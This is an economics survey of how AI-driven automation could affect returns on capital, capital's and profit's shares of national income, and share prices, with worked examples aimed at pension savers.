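Most historical evidence puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor below 1. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) cites a survey whose estimates center on 0.4 to 0.6 and a more recent estimate of 0.5 to 0.7. Even the estimate that Karabarbounis and Neiman used to explain the falling labor share was only about 1.3. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Trammell and Patel, adds some indirect evidence. Among the most advanced countries, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Inventors mostly look for ways to save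 labor, which suggests that labor is the scarce input. If machines had been able to multiply output without more workers, each new technology should have raised the growth rate permanently, but growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady for centuries.

Trammell and Patel nevertheless expect full automation to push the elasticity above 1. A third hammer is of little use to a worker with two hands, but a robot that can do the whole job is useful without a worker. The elasticity depends on which tasks machines can do, so it can change as they become able to do new ones. Estimates from the last century therefore cannot settle what it will be. They are better evidence about the next ten or twenty years, while people still do many of the tasks.

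### Wear and obsolescence

Owners receive the return on capital after depreciation, so the floor alone does not determine whether accumulation continues. Suppose savers keep adding to the capital stock as long as it earns more than 3% after depreciation. With an elasticity of 2, the floor is 16%. If depreciation is 5%, owners always earn at least 11%, so capital grows without limit. If depreciation is 15%, owners could earn as little as 1%, so savers stop adding capital once the return before depreciation has fallen to 18%, when capital is worth almost five years of output.

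In the case with 15% depreciation, capital receives 89% of income but its owners earn only 3%, roughly half of today's return. A high capital share can go with a low return because the income is spread over a much larger stock of capital. An elasticity of 1.5 also produces a high share and a low return, even at 5% depreciation, with capital worth eleven years of output. A pension trustee therefore can't assume that automation will raise returns just because it is bad for wages.

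The economist Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, thinks depreciation will be a serious obstacle to endless accumulation. Physical wear may take only 5% of a machine's value each year, but next year's model can make this year's nearly worthless, and he thinks total depreciation of 30% is plausible for advanced AI hardware. Savers who want a 3% net return would then need 33% before depreciation, and accumulation could continue forever only if capital kept earning that much however large the stock grew. He expects the capital share could reach 50%, 60% or 70% and then stop. Trammell and Patel also expect depreciation to rise, because faster progress makes equipment obsolete sooner and because complex equipment, such as computers, wears out faster than simple equipment. But they think interest rates in a fully automated economy would probably be many times higher than 5%.

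Albrecht raises depreciation while keeping the floor fixed, which is too pessimistic about returns. Last year's machine loses value because a dollar now buys a better one. If the price of a given machine falls by 10% a year and its output keeps its value, the floor per dollar invested rises by about 11% a year. A floor of 16% leaves 1% after deducting 5% for wear and 10% for obsolescence. Seven years later the floor is 33%, and the same deductions leave 18%. If progress stops, the floor stops rising, but the loss from obsolescence stops too. In this simple model, obsolescence can delay endless accumulation but cannot prevent it.

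Albrecht's argument about the value of what the machines make is better. Buyers will pay less for the trillionth chip than for the first. If the price of the output falls as fast as the price of the machines, a dollar invested brings in no more than before, and the 10% loss remains.

### What savers require

Savers decide how much capital there is, so the return also depends on what they will accept. In the textbook model, people weigh spending now against spending later, and in the long run the return settles at

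r = ρ + γg

where ρ is impatience (the return people would want even if their living standards never changed), g is the yearly growth of spending per head, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. In standard models γ is also the risk aversion in the equity premium puzzle. People who expect to be richer later have less reason to save, so it takes a higher return to persuade them. With impatience of 3%, γ of 1.5 and growth of 2%, the return is 6%.

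The capital share does not appear in the rule. If automation raises the share from a third to a half and growth then goes back to 2%, the return also goes back to 6%. The return is higher while people are still building the extra capital, perhaps for decades, which would benefit anyone already invested. But a pension plan would be mistaken to raise its long-run return assumption because profits had taken a larger share of income.

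Faster growth raises the return under the rule. The return would be 10.5% at 5% growth and 18% at 10% growth. These figures depend heavily on γ, and economists disagree about its value. The growth rate in the rule is also that of savers' spending. If the gains from automation went mostly to the owners of capital, their spending would grow faster than the average and they would want a higher return than these figures suggest.

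Where machines can produce without workers and the floor is high enough, technology sets the return and the rule determines growth. A floor of 16% before depreciation, less 5% depreciation, gives a return of 11%, and people with the same preferences would then save enough for their spending to grow by 5.3% a year. More patient people would save more and the economy would grow faster, but the return would still be 11%, because patience lowers the return only when extra capital runs into diminishing returns.

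### Who does the saving

The textbook rule assumes that savers will supply any amount of capital at the same return. Economists who have relaxed that assumption have reached opposite conclusions about how automation affects the return on capital.

Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, assume that fortunes do not last. In any year a household has some chance, p, of losing or spending everything it owns, perhaps because its members die without leaving anything to heirs, or because one generation does not care about the next. The household then has to start again from its wages. Somebody always has to rebuild, and the more important capital is relative to wages, the faster they must do it. That takes a higher return:

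r = ρ + γg + pγ × net capital share

The net capital share is capital's share of income after depreciation, adjusted for growth. In this model, automation permanently raises the return on capital because it raises the capital share.

The effect is modest in their worked example, which sets p at 4.5% a year and uses the rise in the US capital share from 34.5% in 1980 to 43% in 2014. The return rises permanently from 6.5% to 7.2%. Capital grows by 15% relative to output, whereas in a textbook model it would grow by 25%, enough to cancel the whole rise in the return. Automation makes the economy 2.5% more productive in the example, and that gain goes either to workers through wages or to owners through the return. The 0.7-point rise in the return takes slightly more than the whole gain, so average wages end up 1% lower. On the same numbers, the return could not exceed about 13% even if wages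 fell almost to zero.

Moll and colleagues also estimate that the return investors have earned on their wealth has risen by 0.5 to 2 percentage points since 1980, while Treasury yields have fallen. This pattern is consistent with their model, but also with other explanations, such as growing market power.

A pension fund might not receive the 7.2%. The yearly chance of ruin, p, can be read as the chance that a household's only project becomes obsolete and loses all its value. A fund that held every project would lose a few of them every year and earn r − p, which is 2.7% on the paper's numbers, up from 2.0%. Automation still adds 0.7 points under this reading, but to a much smaller return.

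Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, assumes that the people who own AI capital enjoy being wealthy for its own sake, so they save more as they get richer. Workers own nothing and spend their wages. In the long run

r = ρ ÷ (1 + θW)

where W is the owners' wealth and θ is the strength of their wish to hold it. With ρ at 6%, the return is 5% when θW is 0.2 and 3% when it is 1. Automation moves income to people who save more of it, and they accept a lower return on a larger stock of capital. If θ is zero, the return stays at ρ however much capital there is.

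In Caballero's model, the interest rate rises before it falls. Up to a limit, AI capital does not run into diminishing returns, because each new data center adds the equivalent of more workers for other machines to work with. Investors who are too optimistic about AI push up the value of this capital, companies build more of it, and the demand for funds raises interest rates. If enough capital is in place when the optimism eventually fades, the economy stays rich, with higher wages and a lower interest rate than before. Otherwise it returns to where it began. The investors who financed the boom lose money when prices fall, and a pension fund that bought AI shares at the peak would be one of them.

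His numbers only illustrate the mechanism. To support it, he cites Andrews and Farboodi, who found that long-term Treasury yields fall around major AI model releases. That fits a lower long-run interest rate, but yields could also fall because investors became more nervous and wanted safe assets, which would not lower the return on capital.

Whether automation raises or lowers the return in these two models depends largely on how long fortunes last. Trammell and Patel think that AI and family trusts will make it easier to tie up wealth for later generations. If they are right, p falls in Moll and colleagues' model, and the long-run return moves back toward the textbook value even as the capital share rises. The owners in Caballero's model already save this way. Longer-lasting fortunes would therefore favor lower returns, as long as capital still runs into diminishing returns.

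Precautionary saving can also lower the return on capital. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) describes a case in which AI raises productivity enough for households to save more, and the extra capital lowers the return on investment. Households earn an even lower return on their own assets, because automating costs more than the owners gain from it.

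### Aging pushes the other way

Yango models how AI and longer lives together affect the return on capital. In the model, people work and save when young and spend their savings when old. Firms use ordinary capital, which wears out at 8% a year, and AI capital, which wears out at 12%. Higher AI productivity raises the return on capital because firms want more of it, while longer life expectancy lowers the return because workers save more for retirement.

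In Yango's simulation, an improvement in AI raises the return on AI capital by about 0.43% and the real interest rate by 0.08%, while an increase in longevity lowers the interest rate by 0.2%. The two shocks have the same standard deviation. Longevity accounts for about 90% of the variation in the interest rate, and AI accounts for three quarters of the variation in the return on AI capital.

Yango does not forecast that aging will have the larger effect. Yango gives both shocks a standard deviation of 1% and lets them fade, whereas an increase in AI productivity could be hundreds of times larger and permanent. The paper cites Korinek and McKelvey's estimate that quality-adjusted US output of AI services grew by more than 2,000% a year in 2024 and 2025. The direction of the two effects is more reliable than their relative size, and Yango proves that the direction does not depend on the details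 of people's preferences.

The model also depends on young people earning wages. Under full automation they would have little to save, and capital would have to come from people who already owned some. Trammell and Patel point out that wealth would then no longer pass between generations in the usual way, with the young buying assets out of their pay. Less saving by the young would tend to keep capital scarce and its return high, but the young would not own much of it.

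### What happens when AI does the inventing

The saving rule is one way to estimate how much human ingenuity contributed to past returns. In the textbook model, only new ideas can keep output per head growing in the long run, because extra copies of existing machines bring diminishing returns. If impatience is 3% and the return is 6%, growth accounts for the other 3 percentage points. If invention stopped, the return would fall toward 3%. If AI took over inventing at the same pace, the return would not change, because the rule depends on how fast living standards grow, not on who has the ideas.

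In the Canadian example, later buyers still earned 4.0% after growth ended because the calculation held investors' required return fixed. Under the saving rule, investors would accept a lower return because they would no longer expect to be richer later. Share prices would then fall by less than a fifth, or might rise, and new savers would earn less than 4.0%.

Growth models give research an equation of its own. In Jones and Tonetti's version,

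yearly growth of ideas = q × R ÷ Q³

where Q is the stock of ideas, R is the amount spent on research and q is a constant. Dividing by Q³ captures the fact that ideas get harder to find. Each time the stock doubles, research has to increase eightfold to keep ideas growing at the same rate, so growth in ideas of 1% a year needs research to grow by 3% a year.

In older models, people do the research, and the number of researchers cannot outgrow the population forever. If machines can do research, an economy can do more of it by building more machines. New ideas raise output, and part of that output goes into building more research machines, which produce more ideas. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones found in 2019 that the growth rate itself could keep rising if AI did all the work of producing both goods and ideas, but that tasks left to people could hold growth back.

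Jones and Tonetti estimate from US business data that 1% more ideas makes machines about 4% more productive. If machines did everything, 1% more ideas would therefore raise output by at least 4%, and a constant share of that output would pay for at least 4% more research. Keeping ideas growing at the same rate takes only 3% more research, so growth would speed up.

If machines did all the work, output would equal the number of machines times their productivity. The return on capital would rise each time machines improved, and no shortage of workers would pull it down. Suppose the return before depreciation starts at 16%. If machines kept improving by about 4% a year, the rate Jones and Tonetti estimate for US business, the return would double to 32% in 17 years. At the 10% a year they estimate for the computer industry, doubling would take 7 years.

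### The tasks that people keep

Jones and Tonetti do not expect this soon, because they think a few human tasks, which they call weak links, can hold back the whole economy. For example, a hospital with unlimited diagnostic software still needs somebody to help a confused patient through the night. Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution at 0.3. This elasticity is between tasks, not between capital and labor, and at that value doing more of one task makes up very little for doing less of another.

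Software is about 2% of US output. If machines could do all software tasks in unlimited quantity, output would rise by less than 2%. If they could do the same for a third of all work, roughly the share that goes to people doing cognitive work, output would rise by about 18%. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 0.5 instead, the gain would be 50%, and at 0.75 output would more than triple. The owners of the machines would not do well, because the price of their unlimited output would fall almost to zero, and so would total spending on it.

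The long-run outcome depends on whether machines eventually take over the last tasks that limit output. Jones and Tonetti simulate three possibilities. If machines eventually do every task, capital's share of income rises to 100% and growth explodes. If people always keep 3% of the tasks, capital's share falls to zero and growth settles near 0.5% a year, the rate at which people get better at those tasks. If the share of tasks people do shrinks toward zero but never reaches it, capital's share of income stays near today's level.

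For a pension fund, the first forty years matter most, and over that period the pace of automation matters more than how far it eventually goes. If automation continues at the pace of US business since 1950, the three scenarios are almost identical for 75 years. Growth in output per person reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than on the old trend. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry did, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

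Their inputs imply a return on capital for each pace of automation. They assume that people invest 20% of output, that 5% of capital wears out each year, and that population grows by 1% a year. With capital's share at 37%, the return starts at about 10% and is still under 11% in 2075 if automation follows the old pattern. At the computer industry's pace, it would be roughly 20% by 2040. With the same preferences as before, the saving rule gives 17% for that growth rate. If people kept 3% of the tasks forever, growth would be so low that the return under the rule would eventually fall to 3.75%.

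Once machines do all the work, the return on capital depends heavily on the assumed saving rate. A fully automated economy that grows by 10% a year while investing 20% of its output must have a return of about 70%. If it invested 65% instead, the same growth would go with a return of 18%. Trammell and Patel's interest rates "many times higher than 5%" are plausible in either case, but the level would depend on how much of their new income the owners of capital reinvested.

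Jones and Tonetti's historical estimates are less certain than the simulations make them look. They asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each period, a measurement they call "heroic". On their main estimate, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each does. That minimum would be only 0.1 points if automation had proceeded at half the pace ChatGPT reported. It also varies with the elasticity of substitution between tasks, from 2.2 points at an elasticity of 0.1 to 6.2 points at 0.5.

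Others expect much faster growth. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, Bayesian Investor puts Jones's fastest scenario at 13% growth by 2040 and predicts at least 30%, expecting automation to come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that large gains have to wait until the vast majority of weak links are gone. Both expect growth to speed up and disagree mostly about when. The return on capital would normally rise with growth.

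Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank human tasks by complexity and assume that machines take over the simpler ones first. If task complexity has no limit and people can do enough of the most complex tasks, there is always enough work left for them and wages may rise forever. If complexity has a limit, machines can eventually do every task and wages collapse. Wages can also fall earlier, if automation outpaces investment and there are too few machines for the tasks they could do. Capital would then be scarce and earn high returns. They also find that automating productivity growth itself may raise the returns to both labor and capital.

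Trammell and Patel also warn that resources in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, could lower the return on capital. If these held back growth, each new machine would add less to output, just as it does when workers are scarce. They estimate that natural resources now receive no more than 5% of world income, and think this share may stay low for a long time. They expect it to reach 100% eventually, once robot factories and solar panels have filled the available space, and by then the return on machines would have fallen.

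Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, which is not. If AI can do everything of economic value, the economy automates all bottleneck work. It may leave some supplementary work to people, but this does not limit growth. Output then rises in proportion to computing power, so each extra unit adds as much as the last, and the return does not fall as computing power accumulates. People's wages settle at the cost of the computing power that could replace them.

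*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) reaches a similar result but distinguishes hardware from software. Machines need instructions, which can come from people or AI. Once AI can provide all of them, instructions are plentiful, hardware (compute and robots) is scarce, and hardware's share of income rises toward 100%. If that is right, savers who owned hardware would do better than savers who owned software.

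### Higher, equal or lower

The table compares the long-run return on capital in each model with the return before automation.

| Model or argument | Long-run return | Assumption responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook saving rule, capital share rises once | Equal, after a temporary rise | Savers supply any amount of capital at the same return |
| Moll and colleagues | Higher (6.5% to 7.2%) | Households lose their fortunes and have to rebuild them |
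| Caballero | Lower, after a rise during the boom | Owners of AI capital save more as they get richer |
| *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, productivity-led case | Lower | Households save more, and the extra capital earns less |
| Yango | Higher with better AI, lower with longer lives; both effects fade | AI raises the demand for capital, and retirement saving raises the supply |
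| Albrecht | Down to what savers require, 3% to 5% | Obsolescence and diminishing returns eventually stop accumulation |
| Trammell and Patel | Much higher | Machines replace workers in every task, and resources are not yet scarce |
| Restrepo | Does not fall as computing power grows | AI can do all the work that growth depends on |
| Jones and Tonetti, machines do every task | Rises without limit | Machines improve themselves and nothing holds them back |
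| Jones and Tonetti, people keep 3% of tasks | Lower in the end (about 3.75% under the saving rule) | Growth slows to the pace at which people improve |
| Korinek and Suh, scarce resources | Lower | Nobody can make more of an essential input |

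## How much of national income could go to capital, and how much of that is profit

Companies pay shareholders out of profit, which is only part of what capital earns. Much of the income from a robot or an office block goes to replacing it when it wears out, and some goes to lenders. A pension fund therefore needs to know how much of national income might go to capital, and how much of that would be profit. Economists usually estimate capital's share by measuring the labor share, the part of income that goes to workers, and subtracting it from the total.

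### The labor share since 1947

In the second quarter of 2026, American workers received 52.8% of the output of businesses outside farming, the lowest share on record (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, 2026). The share was 63.9% in early 2000 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026). The series goes back to 1947 and peaked at 66.2% in 1960, and since 2010 it has mostly been between 54% and 57% (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026). AI cannot have caused most of the fall since 2000, because most of it happened before 2010. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November 2026 that there had been "relatively little displacement" of workers so far, though he saw signs that AI was replacing younger, less experienced staff in some sectors (Reuters, *Fed's Barr*,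 2026).

The Commerce Department's measure is lower. Workers' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of all US income in the third quarter of 2026, and Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 may be the only year since 1929 in which they get less than half. This measure leaves out the self-employed, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics adds an estimate of what they earn by working. That estimate is unavoidably a guess, because nobody records how much of a self-employed dentist's income comes from treating patients and how much from owning the practice. The Commerce Department also counts housing rents in total income, though renting out housing employs almost nobody.

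Even figures credited to the same agency differ. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) cites the Bureau of Labor Statistics for a fall in the US labor share from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. That cannot be the series Phillips uses, which has never exceeded 66.2%. The level of the labor share is uncertain by several percentage points, but both series show a large fall.

The fall in labor's share is much less clear outside the US. Autor and Kausik find that it rose by only 0.06% a year in ten European countries and Japan between 1995 and 2021. Yet Melina and colleagues, as cited in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026), found that capital's share in advanced economies rose by about 5.5 percentage points from 1980 to 2014. Both can be true if most of the rise in capital's share came before 1995 or in America. A fund that owns shares around the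 world should be cautious about treating the American trend as a global one.

Economists also dispute why the US labor share fell. Autor and Kausik list technology, globalization, weaker unions, an aging workforce and the growing power of large firms. The effect on wages depends on the cause. They calculate that if automation is responsible and markets are competitive, the falling labor share accounted for about 16% of US wage growth between 1954 and 2019, because workers got a smaller share of a much larger output. If market power is responsible, they expect it to lower wages directly.

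Baker (2026), in *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High*, puts corporate profits after tax at 12.2% of US GDP in the third quarter of 2026, up from 10.7% at the end of 2024 and 5.8% in 2000. The labor share is measured for businesses outside farming, which produce about three quarters of GDP, so its fall since 2000 is worth roughly 8% of GDP. A large part of what workers lost therefore probably went to shareholders, though lower corporate taxes also raised after-tax profits. The increase was not limited to technology firms. Between 2019 and mid-2026, profits rose by 303% in computers and electronics and 270% in information, but also by 590% in fossil fuels, while the economy grew by 53.5% before adjusting for inflation.

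### How high the capital share could go

Capital has historically received between 20% and 40% of income in developed countries, according to Trammell and Patel, who argued in December 2025 that full automation would raise its share to nearly 100%. They compare workers and machines in the past to left and right shoes, which people buy together, so spending on one keeps pace with spending on the other. They think this will continue as long as AI leaves some essential work to people, and that labor's share might even rise as spending shifts toward things only people can do. Once no essential work needs people, they argue, extra robots will stay useful however many there are, and almost all income will go to their owners.

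The French economist Thomas Piketty believed that for centuries capital's share of income had risen and fallen with the amount of capital relative to output. His evidence was that both were lower in Britain and France in the mid-twentieth century. If workers could not do without capital, its scarcity should have raised its share. Trammell and Patel reply that governments regulated capital unusually heavily in those years. They also cite the economist Matthew Rognlie, who found that the amount of capital and its share moved in opposite directions once he excluded housing and properly accounted for depreciation.

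Albrecht answered them in January 2026. He accepts that AI may make machines a better substitute for workers and that capital's share would then rise, but he thinks they don't justify going from there to 100%. He sees two ways the share could reach that level. Machines could become perfect substitutes for people, so that nobody has an advantage at anything. Or workers could keep earning something while capital grew so much faster that their pay became a negligible part of total income. The second would require returns to stay permanently above the level needed to cover depreciation and keep savers investing, which he doubts because AI hardware goes out of date so fast.

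Perfect substitution is less distinct from the other route than Albrecht suggests, because both need machines to keep multiplying or getting cheaper. Wages would settle at the cost of the machines that could replace people, as in Restrepo's model, and would not reach zero until those machines cost nothing. With a fixed number of robots at a fixed cost, workers would still receive a good part of income.

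Albrecht says his opponents neglect the middle case, in which capital gets 50% to 70% of income and workers still get the rest. That case is also the most likely for somebody saving for a pension now, even if Trammell and Patel are right about the long run. Suppose capital starts at 40% of income and the elasticity of substitution jumps to 2, a very high value by historical standards. The table shows how much capital per worker is needed to reach a given capital share, and how long that takes.

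| Capital's share | Capital per worker, compared with the start | Years if it grows 5% a year | Years if it grows 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.25 times | 17 | 9 |
| 70% | 12 times | 51 | 26 |
| 90% | 182 times | 107 | 55 |
| 99% | 22,000 times | 205 | 105 |

For a worker forty years from retirement, capital's share of national income would stay below 70% until then at the slower pace and below 90% at the faster one. Both paces are fast by past standards. If machines kept taking over new kinds of work, which the calculation leaves out, the share would rise faster, because capital would gain income from each task they took over as well as from accumulation.

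Economists who follow Daron Acemoglu of MIT get much smaller numbers, because they count the tasks that AI can profitably do. If wages are 60% of national income and AI takes over 5% of paid work in ten years, at most 3 percentage points of national income move from workers to capital. The shift is smaller if the machines cost less than the workers they replace, because the saving lowers prices and raises everyone's real income, including that of the remaining workers. The result depends on how many tasks AI is expected to do, and the same method would give a large number if AI were expected to do nearly all of them.

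Yango also finds a small effect. In that model, 10% more AI capital raises output by 1.4% and wages by 0.35%, so the labor share falls by about 1% (from 60% of income, say, to 59.4%). The rental price of AI capital falls by 4.7%, but the increase in quantity more than offsets this, and AI's share of income rises by about 4%. The labor share falls only if AI capital and workers are good substitutes, with an elasticity above 1. Otherwise it rises.

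*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* has the smallest figure. It adds an AI sector to a climate model, and in its main case AI raises capital's share by 0.01 percentage points by 2100. That figure is mostly an assumption, because the researchers chose settings that produce it. They also set capital's share at 30% at the start, with a ceiling of 34%. In a second case, which treats AI as another industrial revolution, capital accumulation alone raises the share by 5 points by 2100.

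Capital's share of income and AI software's share can also diverge. Growiec and colleagues divide income among physical capital, human thinking and AI software. If AI remains a tool, or can take over only some essential tasks, software's share rises at first and then falls toward zero, because software becomes so plentiful that its price falls faster than its use grows. If the price halves and use grows by only 40%, spending on software falls by 30%. Income then goes back to the scarce inputs, including people. Under full automation, software's share may rise sharply until companies run short of computers and robots to run it on. How high it rises depends partly on how much of the existing machinery built for human operators AI can also run.

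*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) has a model in which spending on AI takes a steadily larger share of income while AI is replacing workers. Each improvement eventually adds less than the one before, but the share does not fall. The two papers could both be right about different decades if the share rises while AI is replacing workers and falls afterward. A fund that paid a high price for software companies during the rise would then suffer during the fall.

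### What capital income is made of

Capital income has four parts, and shareholders get very different amounts of each.

Depreciation is what owners must spend to replace things that wear out or go out of date. The usual statistics count it as capital income, but owners can't spend it on themselves. The normal return is what savers require for tying up their money. Lenders take part of it as interest, homeowners get theirs by living in their houses, and shareholders get the rest of what companies earn. Rents on land and natural resources go mostly to homeowners, landlords, farmers and governments, though listed property and mining companies pass some to shareholders. Pure profit is what a company earns beyond all its costs, including the normal return, because it has a patent, a brand or too few rivals. Nearly all pure profit before tax belongs to shareholders, because lenders get only their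 interest.

Round numbers illustrate how much the split of capital income matters. Suppose capital is worth three years of output, 5% of it wears out each year and savers require a 4% return. Depreciation then takes 15% of national income and the normal return 12%. If workers get 60% and land and resources 5%, the remaining 8% is pure profit. If automation then moves 30 percentage points of income from workers to capital, capital's share rises to 70%, the top of Albrecht's middle range. That extra income could go to owners of AI chips, which lose 30% of their value each year, to owners of robots, which lose 5%, or to companies with market power.

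| Share of national income, % | Today | Chips | Long-lived robots | Market power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Depreciation | 15 | 41 | 32 | 15 |
| Normal return | 12 | 16 | 25 | 12 |
| Land and resources | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Pure profit | 8 | 8 | 8 | 38 |
| Normal return plus pure profit | 20 | 24 | 33 | 50 |

Capital's share is 70% in all three automated economies, but the part that can reach investors in companies ranges from 24% to 50%. Trammell and Patel expect automation to raise an index fund's dividends, partly because the income will go to companies and robot factories have no use for ordinary houses. They are probably right that dividends will rise, but the table suggests that the increase could be disappointing.

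Economists can't observe pure profit directly, so they estimate it by subtracting an assumed normal return from capital's income. If savers required 3% in the example, today's pure profit would be 11% of income, and if they required 6% it would be 2%. Simcha Barkai, whom Autor and Kausik cite, argued in 2020 that the normal return's share of US income had fallen with interest rates, that labor's share had fallen too, and that pure profit's share had grown as a result. If shareholders kept requiring high returns despite low interest rates, pure profit calculated from the same accounts would be much smaller.

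The long-lived robots raise owners' share of national income by 13 percentage points, but only after somebody builds robots worth more than three years of national output. Suppose a company keeps back 100 of dividends, buys robots with it, and earns 4 a year after depreciation. If its shareholders require a 4% return, they are no better off than if they had taken the 100. The company's profit and the country's profit share have both risen, but the shareholders paid for the increase with the dividends they gave up. Existing shares gain value only if the robots earn more than the required return, as they might while robots are scarce.

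### Chips that lose their value

Chips contribute so little to profit because they lose value quickly. Albrecht's figure for advanced AI hardware is a loss of 30% in a year. If savers require a 4% return, the owner of a chip that costs 100 needs customers to pay 34 a year, and 30 of that only covers the chip's lost value. An AI model that cost a great deal to train can also lose value quickly. It may run perfectly for decades, but it stops earning much once a rival releases a better one.

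Company accounts may not show this at first. If a company spreads the cost of a chip that cost 100 evenly over six years, it deducts 17 in the first year, when the chip has lost 30, so its reported profit is 13 too high. The overstatement grows while the company is buying more chips each year, and reverses when it stops or has to write off the old ones. Investors who apply an ordinary price-earnings ratio to such profits will pay too much. The US national accounts partly correct for this by replacing companies' depreciation figures with the government's own estimates. On that basis, corporate profits rose by $206.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and by $384.0 billion in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). If AI chips lose value faster than the government assumes, those figures are too high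 as well.

### Competition among AI suppliers

Suppose a company pays a clerk 60 a year, and an AI system can do the same job for 10, which just covers the cost of the chips, including a normal return. If only one supplier has such a system, it can charge almost 60 and make a pure profit of nearly 50. If ten suppliers have one, they undercut each other until the price is 10. The clerk's employer and its rivals then each save 50, and competition among them passes the saving on to their customers. In both cases the clerk loses 60. Almost 9 of the 10 goes on replacing chips, leaving a normal return of about 1, so shareholders as a group gain about 51 in the first case and about 1 in the second.

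Barr described the same two possibilities for the whole economy. AI could become "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity", as the internet did, or a few companies could collect most of the gains. Growiec and colleagues lean toward the second, because training a leading model costs a great deal but copying it onto more computers costs almost nothing. A market like that tends to have a few winners. They would keep most of the gains only if they did not undercut each other, though, and a company can sometimes switch AI suppliers more easily than it could replace its staff. High training costs may also leave suppliers with large revenues but little pure profit, since each must keep paying for new models to hold on to its customers.

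*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) gives figures for the case in which suppliers keep their pricing power. It separates the competitive return on robots from the rent that AI owners charge for their intellectual property, which it sets at about an eighth of output. Wossnig considers this conservative. The rent rises to a quarter of output, and in the extreme approaches half, if pricing power grows as AI becomes essential or if AI does whole jobs instead of helping people with theirs. An eighth of output would be a very large addition to the 8% of pure profit in the example, but Wossnig chose that figure rather than estimating it from what AI companies earn. The rent also goes to the AI's owners wherever they live, so British pension funds would get some of it only if they owned shares in the American or Chinese suppliers, some of which may be private.

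### What a rising profit share is worth

Earnings grow at roughly the rate of the economy plus the rate at which profit's share of it is rising. If profits go from 10% to 20% of national income over 20 years, the share doubles, and

2^(1/20) = 1.035

so earnings grow about 3.5 percentage points a year faster than the economy. Once the share stops at 20%, the extra growth stops too. To keep it up, profits would have to reach 40% after another 20 years and 80% after 20 more, and they would pass 100% in the 67th year. Spread over a forty-year career, one doubling is worth 1.7 points a year. Over the 75 years that Canada's actuaries project, it is worth 0.9.

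American shareholders have already had one such doubling. On Baker's figures, after-tax profits rose from 5.8% to 12.2% of GDP over 26 years, which added about 2.9 points a year to earnings growth. Another doubling would take them to about 24% of GDP. The share has recently risen much faster. EconoTimes' *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (2026) reports that earnings grew by 23% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while the economy grew by 6% before adjusting for inflation. At those rates, the share would double in less than five years and profits would exceed GDP in fourteen.

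How much a saver gains depends on when the profit share rises. If the profit share stays the same and shares return 4% a year after inflation, a worker who saves 1 unit a year for forty years ends with 95 units. If the profit share doubles during the first twenty years and share prices follow earnings, the worker ends with 125 units. If it doubles during the last twenty years, the worker ends with 170, because they own more shares while the extra growth lasts. A worker who starts saving after the doubling ends with 95 again. But if competition, taxes or stronger unions cut the profit share from 20% back to 10% over that worker's first twenty years, shares would return only about 0.6% a year during that time.

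## How faster growth and higher interest rates change share prices

A rising profit share helps savers in those examples because share prices rise in step with earnings. If AI also raised interest rates, prices might not keep up. A share is worth the dividends it will pay, each discounted back to today, and a higher interest rate makes distant dividends worth less. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that AI powerful enough to speed up growth would raise interest rates a great deal, and conclude that it could raise or lower share prices.

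### Why good news about growth can lower prices

The calculation combines the Gordon formula (return = dividend yield + growth) with the saving rule, r = ρ + γg, where ρ is impatience and γ, which measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value, is also called curvature. If dividends grow as fast as spending, then

dividend yield = ρ + (γ − 1) × g

and the price of a share, as a multiple of next year's dividend, is 1 divided by that yield.

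Suppose impatience is 1%, curvature is 2 and the economy grows by 2% a year. Shares return 5%, the dividend yield is 3%, and a share costs 33 times its dividend. If everybody then learns that growth will be 6% from today, the required return rises to 13% and the dividend yield to 7%. The share price falls by 57%, to 14 times the dividend, even though the economy will grow faster.

People who expect to be much richer soon want to spend some of that future money now, so they try to sell shares or borrow. But today's output has not grown yet, so they cannot all spend more. Share prices fall until the expected return reaches 13%, when people are willing to wait.

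Anyone who keeps their shares and reinvests the dividends then earns 13% a year instead of 5%, and after about eleven and a half years has as much as they would have had at 5%. The table shows the effect on the worker who saves 1 unit a year for forty years and would have retired with 121 units if growth had stayed at 2%.

| Years to retirement when the news arrives | Units at retirement |
|---|---|
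| 0 | 52 |
| 5 | 78 |
| 10 | 115 |
| 20 | 244 |
| 40 | 1,014 |

For someone still saving, the break-even point is between ten and eleven years, slightly earlier than for someone who has stopped, because new contributions buy shares at lower prices. The younger workers in the table gain only if they keep earning and saving, which widespread automation might prevent.

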